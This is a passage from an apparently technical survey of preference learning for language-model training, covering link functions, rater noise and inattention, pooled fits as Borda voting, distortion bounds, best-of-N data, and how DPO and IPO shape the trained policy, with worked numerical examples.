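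This assumption may fail when an improvement is small but obvious. Raters would probably call a draft with one corrected typo "slightly better", but nearly all of them would choose it. The label 0.75 would then understate the preference probability, because "slightly" describes the size of the improvement, while z is meant to be the share of people who prefer the draft. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This fixes the definition, but each rater then has to guess how many other people would prefer the answer.

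*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* puts the grades in the model's output instead. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and the chance that A wins is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sum_{s} p_A(s) \sum_{t < s} p_B(t)$$

Suppose A gets a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 2 with probability 0.4, while B is equally likely to get a 2 or a 1. Then A wins with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is the probability of equal ratings, which the formula counts as a win for neither. Two answers with identical rating distributions therefore each win less than half the time, so an analyst has to treat the remainder as ties or split it between the two answers.

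Unlike a single reward, the distribution can have two peaks, as it should for a joke that some raters love and others hate. Comparisons don't determine what a rating means in absolute terms, so the researchers also train on labels of good, normal or bad. They report accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. If ratings are continuous and follow Gumbel distributions of fixed shape, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry-Luce.

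### Careless answers

Under either standard link, the chance of an upset shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. The chance that a rater clicks without reading does not. Paul Christiano and colleagues dealt with this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which trained game-playing and robotics agents on human comparisons of short clips. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. With ε for the rate of random answers,

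$$P(A \text{ over } B) = (1 - \varepsilon)F(d) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

The ε/2 appears because half of the random clicks land on A. If 10% of clicks are random, the probability of choosing A stays between 5% and 95%, however large the reward gap.

This floor also keeps one wrong label from moving the rewards far. The table shows how strongly a label moves the rewards when the worse answer wins, with both links in logistic units.

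| Gap between the answers | Logistic | Logistic, ε = 10% | Gaussian | Gaussian, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 1.58 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 2.22 | 0.01 |

With the mixture, a very surprising label has almost no effect on the fit, because the model treats it as a random click. This removes the main practical objection to the Gaussian link, that it is too sensitive to errors on lopsided pairs.

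Allowing for random clicks makes the loss non-convex, so a search that starts with badly wrong rewards can get stuck, and it's safer to start from an ordinary fit. It also widens the gaps between rewards. A 90% preference means a logistic gap of 2.20 without random clicks and 2.83 with ε at 10%. If ε is too high, the best-fitting gap can be infinite. With ε at 10%, the model caps the win rate at 95%, so an answer that wins 97 comparisons out of 100 gets an infinite gap even though it lost three times.

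A developer can estimate ε by mixing in questions with an obvious answer. If raters get 2% of these wrong, ε is about 4%. Estimating it from ordinary comparisons is harder, because only lopsided pairs show the minimum error rate clearly.

### Differences that raters fail to notice

A random click has nothing to do with the answers, but a rater's attention often does. Anyone can see that an answer is incoherent, while finding an error in step 12 of a proof takes effort. Xing models the log-odds of choosing A over B as

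$$\ell_{AB} = h_{AB} + a_{AB}\big(R(A) - R(B)\big)$$

R is the *deliberative reward*, the score the rater would give after considering everything relevant. The multiplier $a_{AB}$ measures how much attention the rater gives the pair, and $h_{AB}$ is a habit that favours one answer whatever its quality, such as a taste for bullet points. The form comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh better decisions against the cost of gathering information. If information costs κ per unit, the log-odds under the best strategy equal a default tendency plus the difference in payoff divided by κ. Xing says this theory motivates the formula for observed labels, but the formula does not fully follow from it.

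Suppose a sound proof is 3 units better than one with a hidden error, and the raters' attention a is 0.1. Attention multiplies the gap, so the log-odds are 0.3 and raters choose the sound proof 57% of the time. They would choose the better proof just as often if they gave full attention (a = 1) to two proofs that differ by only 0.3. A Bradley-Terry-Luce fit therefore gives both pairs the same small gap. Even finding out which answer is better takes many more labels when attention is low. For small gaps, the number needed grows with 1/a², so cutting attention to a tenth means about 100 times as many labels.

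Xing's condition for an exact Bradley-Terry reward is the additivity rule again: the log-odds must sum to zero around every cycle. Equal attention to every pair meets the condition, since it only rescales the rewards. Unequal attention generally fails it, and the fit can then get the order wrong. In Xing's example A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, with no habits:

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Share choosing the better answer |
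|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The logistic fit ranks B above A even though the majority is right about every pair. With equal numbers of comparisons per pair, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, and the fit has to match those win totals.

At least the cycle test can detect this failure. A consistent preference for a format passes the test. Suppose each answer i gets a bonus $b_i$ for its format, so that $h_{AB} = b_A - b_B$, and attention is a for every pair. The bonuses cancel around any cycle, and the exact Bradley-Terry reward is

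$$r(i) = a R(i) + b_i$$

For example, let attention be 1 and let A, B and C have deliberative rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0. If B uses bullet points and raters habitually add 1 for them, the fitted rewards are 2, 2.5 and 0. These rewards reproduce every preference probability, including the 62% probability that a rater chooses B over A, and would be perfectly calibrated on held-out data. But a policy trained on them would learn that bullet points are worth more than the difference in quality between A and B.

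An analyst who suspects this can estimate the bonus for bullet points as a separate parameter, much like the bonus for first place, but can't tell from the labels whether to subtract it. Bullet points may distract raters, or they may make answers more useful. Xing proves more generally that for *any* set of deliberative rewards, some set of habits reproduces the observed probabilities exactly.

Response times might separate some close calls from large gaps. Xing reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, with choices averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. However, this was a visual task with all the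 evidence in plain view, so it doesn't show that response times would reveal an error in a proof that the rater never noticed.

Xing also looked for cycles in the Chatbot Arena votes, using 74 pairs among 32 language models with ties removed. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). This agrees with Makur and Singh's finding that the logistic model fails for larger groups of language models, though the misfit is only a few thousandths of a bit per comparison. When Xing counted ties as half wins, the evidence for cycles weakened to p = 0.06. Xing acknowledges that cycles aren't specific to attention, because pooling votes from users who want different things can also produce them.

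### When raters want different things

Suppose 70% of raters value A over B by 1 unit, and the other 30% value B over A by 4. Each rater follows the logistic link. The pooled probability of choosing A is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-4) = 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018 = 0.517$$

A single reward fitted to these choices puts A ahead by 0.07. But the average reward difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, which favours B. More data would make the estimate of 0.07 more precise but wouldn't correct its sign.

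This happens because the curve flattens at large gaps. The minority cares four times as much, but a gap of 4 moves a rater's choice probability only about twice as far from 50% as a gap of 1 does. If each rater followed the Gaussian curve instead, the pooled probability would be 0.508, and the fit would still favour A.

The average assumes that a unit of reward means the same for both groups. But reward is measured in units of each rater's own noise, so a gap of 4 could mean that the minority cares more, or only that it chooses more consistently.

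### Pooled fitting as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a pooled fit does in general. They call anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input *hidden context*, and the rater's identity is one example. They prove that the pooled logistic fit ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the others:

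$$BC(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{B} P(A \text{ over } B)$$

The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for each place in a voter's ranking. The fit ranks answers by total wins because it makes each answer's predicted total equal its actual total. If A's fitted reward is higher than B's, the model predicts that A does better than B against each of the other answers and wins more than half of their direct comparisons, so A's total must be higher. This argument requires every pair to come up equally often and every answer to have its own reward, fitted without constraints. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that if rewards must be a weighted sum of features, the fit can rank B above A even when every rater prefers A.

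A Borda winner can lose a majority vote against another option. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 pairwise votes, blue 6 and green 2, so the pooled fit puts red first, although three of the five like blue best. The fitted rewards predict that red beats blue 58% of the time, but only 40% of the five prefer red to blue.

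Including green changes the winner, although no rater ranks it first. With only red and blue in the data, blue would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that adding options similar to existing ones can change the winner in the same way. Raters can also gain by lying. If two of blue's supporters falsely put red last, blue gets 6 votes and red gets 5.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order of average rewards, apart from some unusual distributions, if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The orders stop matching when one answer matters enormously to a few people. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US aid for low-income students. The chatbot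 learns to leave the grants out, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a method sensitive to strong preferences could end up serving whoever holds the most extreme ones.

They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where raters judged helpfulness in one half of the data and harmlessness in the other. The hidden context is the instruction the rater received. They then gave each reward model pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful answers, and counted how often it preferred the harmful one.

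| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with a distribution of rewards, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row outputs a probability for each of several reward levels, much like the ordinal probabilistic model, but counts equal levels as half a win for each answer. Scoring an answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution penalizes answers that look good by one standard and terrible by the other. The improvement came from this cautious scoring, because without it the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. Cautious scoring suits this case because one of the two standards is safety, but it would be a poor rule for judging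 a joke that half the raters love.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds how far a method's average utility can fall below the best achievable. In its model, each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every answer, and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The constant β measures how reliably users choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, they pick an answer with utility 1 over an answer with utility 0 99.3% of the time. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 means that the method achieves the best average utility for every population.

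If each user labels only one pair and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

This is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between zero and a gap of β, so it measures how much the curve flattens. For a straight line it would be 1. The pooled logistic fit has a distortion of at most D² if there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy.

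| β | D, which no method can beat | D², the limit for the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The proof uses populations like this one. At β = 5, let 20% of users give answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the other 80% give A 0 and every other answer 0.1. All comparisons then come out almost exactly even, so the labels give almost no sign that A's average utility is 0.20, against 0.08 for each of the others. If each user labelled several pairs, a method that tracked who gave which labels might detect the minority, which is a good reason to store rater identities.

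A KL limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy increases the pooled fit's distortion, which can then grow exponentially with β. In the construction behind this result, raters mostly compare A and B with a third answer, C, and seldom compare A with B directly. The fit gets the comparisons with C roughly right but puts A and B in the wrong order. The reference policy almost never produces C, and the KL limit stops training from changing that, so training has to choose between A and B using rewards that rank them wrongly. Nash learning from human feedback, which uses the preference probabilities directly instead of a reward, keeps a distortion of D whatever the KL limit.

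These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires raters to compare a very different mix of answers from the mix the reference policy produces. Developers often draw the answers from that policy or a similar one, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the two mixes match. They also apply the results to Chatbot Arena, which uses the same pooled fit. Its top-ranked language model could in theory have a much lower average utility than another model on the list, and the gap could be wider because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

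### Does one rater per pair rescue the majority?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why training on human feedback works so well if pooled fitting can overrule majorities. They answer that developers usually collect only one label per pair. They prove that if every pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label, any answer that beats all the others comes first in the fitted ranking, and the ranking matches the full majority order if there is one. This follows from the Borda count, because with n answers, one that beats every other has n − 1 wins, and no other answer can have more than n − 2.

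But "majority" here means one person's choice. In the colour example, suppose a randomly chosen member of the group labels each pair. Blue beats both rivals with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Red beats both with probability 40%, because everyone prefers it to green and 40% prefer it to blue. The other 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle and all three rewards are equal. So red, the Borda winner, is still more likely than blue to come first. The theorem shows that the fit follows the labels, which is weaker than following the population's preferences. The theorem also treats each prompt separately, whereas a reward model learns one function from many prompts, so labels from different raters on similar prompts are pooled again.

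Xiao and colleagues call the result largely a by-product of tight labelling budgets. They propose that developers who collect several labels per pair replace those labels with the majority verdict before fitting. The fitted model then ranks answers by how many others they beat (the Copeland rule), which ranks blue first.

Majority verdicts don't help in the 70/30 case. With enough labels, A's 52% majority would become a single verdict for A, and the data would no longer show the minority's strong preference. To recover it, a developer would have to identify the two groups, for example from several labels per rater, and fit a separate reward to each. The developer could then weight the resulting gaps of 1 and −4 by group size or in some other way.

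## What a wrong curve does to the reward and the trained policy

If no set of rewards can reproduce the raters' choices, how useful the fitted rewards are depends on what they converge to as more data is collected, and on whether the developer needs only their order or also the size of the differences between them.

### What the logistic fit converges to

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out the limit of the logistic fit without assuming that the logistic link is right. Let p be the true probability that raters prefer A to B, and q the probability that the model gives. The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* between them is

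$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The divergence is zero when q equals p, and otherwise it is the expected extra loss per comparison from predicting q instead of p. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected logistic loss is a constant plus a weighted average of these divergences, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. With unlimited data, the fit therefore finds the probabilities that are closest to the true ones, as measured by this average, among those the logistic model can produce. This is called a *projection*. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) had already written the reward-model loss in the same form in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. The argument also works for other links.

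The fit measures closeness by divergence, so errors of the same size can count differently. Predicting 60% when the truth is 50% gives a divergence of 0.020, while predicting 89% when the truth is 99% gives 0.081, so the fit penalizes underrating a near-certain preference more heavily. It also weights each pair by how often the pair appears in the dataset. If the link is right, the fit can bring every divergence to zero at once and the weights make no difference. If the link is wrong, two developers who ask the same raters about different mixes of pairs will get different rewards.

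Pukdee and colleagues checked this on synthetic data with 16 items. They altered a set of logistic preferences so that no rewards could reproduce them, without changing the projection. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted rewards approached the same target for both sets of preferences. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences, but most of the error remained for the altered ones, at 6.6 points.

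### Rewards that record how the pairs were made

In some preference datasets, no rater compares the two answers in a pair. The developer takes the "chosen" answers from one source and the "rejected" answers from another. Suppose the two are drawn independently for each prompt, with probabilities p₊(y) and p₋(y) for an answer y. The dataset then contains A chosen over B with probability p₊(A)p₋(B), and the reverse with probability p₊(B)p₋(A). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of A over B, and these fit the logistic link exactly with

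$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}$$

For example, suppose the chosen answers come from a strong language model that uses bullet points 60% of the time, and the rejected ones from a weaker model that uses them 20% of the time. A reward model that uses only the format would give answers with bullet points a reward of log 3, or 1.10, and answers without them log 0.5, or −0.69. It would predict that the answer with bullet points was chosen in 86% of mixed pairs. That is correct for this dataset, so the model would pass a calibration check, although nobody expressed a preference for bullet points.

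The formula fails if the two answers in a pair depend on each other. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of a chosen answer made by editing the rejected one, and suggest treating such data as a warning that the logistic model may not fit.

A common way to build pairs is *best-of-N* sampling, in which a language model generates N answers to a prompt and a judge picks the best as the chosen one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, apply the log-ratio formula to this method. In their simplest version, the judge never makes a mistake and the rejected answer is a separate draw from the same language model. Let F(y) be the chance that a single draw is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it is worse. The best of N draws is y with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N. If a language model gives four answers equally often, with A the best and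 D the worst, the fitted gaps are:

| N | C above D | B above C | A above B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 5.54 | 3.21 | 2.24 |

The rewards always put the answers in the right order, as Pukdee and colleagues prove, but their sizes depend on N, which is unrelated to how good the answers are.

Reward gaps also depend on what else the language model tends to write. Suppose N is 2 and every answer is good, middling or bad, with good and bad ones equally common. The gap between good and bad is 1.24 if 10% of the answers are middling, and 2.94 if 80% are. Pukdee and colleagues therefore advise developers who want a reward model to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones to generate plenty of mediocre answers that fall between them.

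In practice, the rejected answer usually comes from the same N draws, either at random or as the worst of them. The better answer then wins every time, so the rewards would grow without limit unless bounded. Bounded rewards approach those of the independent version as N grows.

A larger N widens the gaps, which makes the order easier to learn from a few pairs. With prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2 but required generating twice as many answers. However, a large N produces mostly comparisons with the very best answers and few between middling ones. On synthetic data with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percent.

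### Uses that need order and uses that need size

Many products generate several answers and return the one with the highest reward. Replacing every reward r with g(r), where g is any increasing function, doesn't change which answer that is. A reward model trained with N = 8 would therefore pick the same answers as one trained with N = 2, despite the differences in the table. The ranking on a leaderboard wouldn't change either, but an average reward could, because it depends on the sizes of the differences.

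Fitting the wrong link can change the order of the rewards as well as their spacing. Suppose raters follow the Gaussian link and the true rewards of four answers are 3.1 for B, 3.0 for A, 1.5 for D and 0 for C. Raters compare only A with C, D with C, and B with D. These comparisons form a chain with no loops, so a logistic fit matches all three win percentages exactly. It puts A 6.6 above C. It puts B only 5.5 above C, by adding the gap between C and D to the gap between D and B. A therefore ranks above B, because the logistic link stretches one large gap more than two smaller ones. If raters had compared every pair equally often, the logistic fit would have ranked the answers by total wins and put B first.

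### The policy that a KL penalty produces

Training a policy on a reward usually means maximizing

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward of the answers that the policy π produces. The second is the KL divergence between π and the reference policy π_ref, which is normally the language model before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of this penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the penalty keeps the policy close to the answers on which the reward model is accurate and keeps the answers varied. Without it, the best policy would always give the single answer with the highest reward, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes, so only the order of the rewards would matter.

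With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective leaves

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy. Its odds for two answers are

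$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

The size of the gap now matters a great deal, because it appears in an exponent.

Suppose raters follow the Gaussian link, A's reward is 2 above B's, and B's is 1 above C's. Raters prefer A to B 97.7% of the time and B to C 84.1% of the time. A logistic fit to these two pairs gives gaps of 3.760 and 1.668, so the first gap is 2.25 times the second instead of twice as large. Rescaling can't remove this difference, because multiplying the Gaussian rewards by 1.668 makes the smaller gaps agree but raises the larger one only to 3.336. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives all three answers equally often, the rescaled Gaussian rewards lead to a policy that gives A 28 times as often as B, compared with 43 times for the logistic rewards.

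The raters' odds are also 43 to 1. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, a policy trained on logistic rewards chooses between A and B just as the raters do. This fits the interpretation proposed by Dumoulin and colleagues, that a logistic reward is the logarithm of a probability distribution the rater implicitly holds over answers.

If raters also compare A with C, they choose A 99.87% of the time, and no set of rewards can match all three percentages under the logistic curve. The fitted rewards then depend on how often raters compare each pair.

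| Rewards used | A above B | B above C | Policy's odds, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, rescaled | 3.34 | 1.67 | 28 to 1 |
| Logistic, without A against C | 3.76 | 1.67 | 43 to 1 |
| Logistic, every pair equally often | 3.88 | 1.69 | 48 to 1 |
| Logistic, A against C ten times as often as the others | 4.32 | 1.74 | 75 to 1 |

The raters have the same opinions in every row. Tuning β can correct the overall scale of the reward but not the ratio between the two gaps.

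How much this matters depends on β and on which answers the developer cares about. Across the table, the policy's probability of giving A rises only from 95.9% to 98.5%, while its probability of giving B falls from 3.4% to 1.3%. Most users would see little difference, but a developer who wants to preserve a rare style of answer would lose more than half of it. A strong penalty (β = 5) shrinks the odds in the first two rows to 1.9 and 2.1, while under a weak one (β = 0.1) both policies almost never give B.

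The usual checks are unlikely to reveal the problem. In the third row, the logistic fit's expected loss is only 0.0004 per comparison above the lowest possible, because the pairs it gets wrong have nearly certain outcomes. The figure of 28 to 1 is correct only if the developer wants to maximize the average Gaussian reward, which is measured in units of the raters' noise.

### Where the logistic link enters DPO

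Rafailov and colleagues use the formula for the best policy in reverse. If every reward has a best policy, then a policy π can stand in for the reward it is best for:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so it's very expensive to estimate. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt and cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Write h for the policy's log-odds of A against B, minus the reference policy's:

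$$h = \log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

The reward difference is then βh. Nothing so far has involved a link function. The logistic link enters only in the last step, where DPO sets the probability that A is preferred to σ(βh). If A is the answer that the rater chose, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h)$$

A developer who prefers the Gaussian link could use −log Φ(βh) instead and leave the rest of the derivation unchanged. DPO doesn't avoid the distortion in the table. If the policy can represent any distribution over answers, logistic DPO reaches the same odds of 43, 48 or 75 to 1 as a separate reward model followed by KL-penalized training.

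For a single pair, the gradient raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β(1 − σ(βh)), which is the logistic pull from the section on fitting multiplied by β. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weight could make the language model degenerate. With a Gaussian link, the policy would react more strongly to wrong labels on lopsided pairs than with the logistic link.

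### When preferences are nearly certain

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) object to using log-odds as rewards. On that scale, raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 91%. The KL penalty therefore has less effect as preferences become more certain. If A always beats B, the log-odds are infinite, and the best policy never gives B, whatever the penalty's weight β.

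This can happen even when people in general disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all choose it 51% of the time. With one label per pair, every observed preference is 0% or 100%. The Gaussian link has the same weakness, because its inverse also goes to infinity at 100%.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think training with a separate reward model suffers less from this problem, because developers regularize the reward model, which makes it underfit the labels. The gaps between its rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, although developers can still stop training early.

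Their alternative, *identity preference optimization* (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the preference probability, so an answer's reward is its average chance of beating an answer drawn from some fixed source. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as the usual KL-penalized objective with this win rate as the reward. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so training can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most e^(1/β).

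Like DPO, IPO needs no separate reward model. For each labelled pair, with A the chosen answer, its loss is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Suppose A and B are the only answers and a share p of the labels favour A. The labels for A pull h towards 1/(2β) and those for B pull it towards −1/(2β). The average loss is lowest at

$$h = \frac{2p-1}{2\beta}$$

DPO would give h = log(p/(1 − p))/β. IPO replaces the logistic curve with a straight line, so even a unanimous preference moves the policy only a finite distance from the reference policy.

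IPO's straight-line link compresses large reward gaps, whereas the logistic link stretches them. In the example with Gaussian gaps of 2 between A and B and 1 between B and C, if all three answers are equally common, their average win rates differ by 0.371 and 0.235. The ratio of these differences is 1.58, compared with a true ratio of 2 and the 2.25 from the logistic fit to two pairs. If the developer chooses β so that the policy's odds of B against C match those from the rescaled Gaussian rewards, its odds of A against B are 14 to 1 instead of 28 to 1.

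*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss controls only the ratio between two answers' probabilities. If training makes both answers ten times less likely, the loss doesn't change, and the lost probability can go to answers that no rater has seen. DPO has the same weakness.

The policy may also keep favouring the worse answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) observes that IPO trains the policy to raise the log-odds of the better answer above the reference policy's by a fixed margin of 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 148. If the reference policy gives the worse answer 1,000 times as often as the better one, a policy with zero loss still gives it about seven times as often.

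IPO's results also depend on where the sampled answers come from. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this dependence. Applied to the same Gaussian example with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the IPO formula gives these odds:

| Answers sampled | Policy's odds, A to B |
|---|---|
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 86 to 1 |
| All equally often | 41 to 1 |
| 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | 9 to 1 |

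If the logistic link were right, DPO would give the same policy for all three mixes.

Chen and colleagues prove that IPO preserves the order of the answers for any mix of sampled answers if the preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which both the logistic and Gaussian links imply. Under weaker conditions, IPO can change the order. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. With equal sampling, B has a higher win rate than A, so IPO favours B. If B and C are equally common, A comes first only if it makes up more than 96% of the sampled answers.

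Sampling matters more when developers train in rounds and collect new preferences on the current policy's answers. Chen and colleagues show that each round can shift the sample towards the preferred answers, which widens the gaps in the next round. For some settings the policy collapses onto very few answers, and with circular preferences it can oscillate, so IPO's bounded reward isn't enough to prevent these problems. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence, and find similar behaviour in DPO.

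Another repair keeps the log-odds but prevents them from becoming infinite. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term to the reward model's own training, so that the loss is lowest at a finite gap. The paper says this theoretically guarantees that over-optimization is prevented. That claim seems too strong, since a finite reward can still favour the wrong answer.

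### What a larger network cannot repair

If the log-odds don't add up, DPO has an error that no network can remove, even with uncertain preferences and plenty of data. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this error with a quantity they call *triangle-curl*. The *curl* of three answers is the amount by which their true log-odds miss in the cycle test. The triangle-curl, I, is the average squared curl over randomly drawn triples of answers, so it is zero exactly when the logistic model holds.

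Wills and colleagues then compare the lowest loss that any set of rewards can reach with the loss of a model that predicts every pair perfectly. The difference is at most I/24. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the difference is also at least δ²I/6. A larger network can approximate the best rewards more closely, but only a model that uses more than reward differences can achieve a lower loss than those rewards.

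We can see how tight these limits are by treating the percentages of 75%, 80% and 85% in the three-answer data as exact. The curl is then 0.75. The upper limit on the excess loss per comparison between different answers is 0.0078, and the lower limit is 0.0004 if we restrict probabilities to between 11% and 89%. The logistic fit's actual excess loss is 0.0048. The theory gives the right order of magnitude, but the upper limit is about 20 times the lower one.

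Coherent raters can produce a large curl. In the Gaussian example, the raters follow Thurstone's model perfectly, but the curl is −1.18, larger in size than in the three-answer data. The excess loss there was only 0.0004, so curl and loss can rank departures differently. Curl gives great weight to nearly certain pairs, which also have the most influence on the policy's odds.

Wills and colleagues also relate loss to accuracy, which is how often the policy raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to the reference. They show that accuracy falls short of its maximum by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. For the three-answer data this bound is 10 percentage points, but the actual shortfall is zero because the fit orders every pair correctly.

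High accuracy in this sense doesn't guarantee good answers. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad answer 100 times as often as a good one, and DPO learns a reward gap of 2 in the right direction with β = 1. The odds of the good answer rise by a factor of 7.4. This counts as a success, but the policy still gives the bad answer about 14 times as often as the good one.

The theory assumes that no preference is completely certain, so it doesn't cover the case that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues worry about most. Wills and colleagues also leave estimating triangle-curl from real data to future work.

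## Training without fixing the curve in advance

In all the fits so far, the developer chose the curve before looking at the data. A developer who doesn't trust any particular curve can estimate the curve along with the rewards, learn only the order of the answers, or do without rewards.

### What choices reveal when the curve is unknown

Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, and all we know about the curve is that it rises and passes through 50% at a reward gap of zero. From this pair alone, we can infer only that A has the higher reward. The gap could be any positive number, because for each one, some such curve gives 80%.

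More answers per prompt help determine the curve because reward gaps add up. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D, each 60% of the time. If the same curve applies to every pair, these equal percentages mean equal reward gaps, which we can call one step each. A is then two steps above C and three above D. If A beats C 66% of the time and D 75% of the time, the curve must pass through 60%, 66% and 75% at one, two and three steps. A logistic curve that gives 60% at one step would give 69% and 77% at two and three. Once the curve is known, a 75% preference on any other prompt also means a gap of three steps.

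Three answers to one prompt are not enough to determine the curve. In the three-answer data, reward gaps of 1 and 2 fit the percentages exactly under one rising curve, and gaps of 1 and 10 fit them exactly under a different one. We need answers with many different gaps, including very small ones, to determine the curve's shape.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves that sufficiently varied answers determine the rewards up to shift and scale. Suppose two sets of rewards, each with its own curve, predict the same probabilities. Some increasing function m then converts gaps in one set into gaps in the other. Gaps add up in both sets, so

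$$m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)$$

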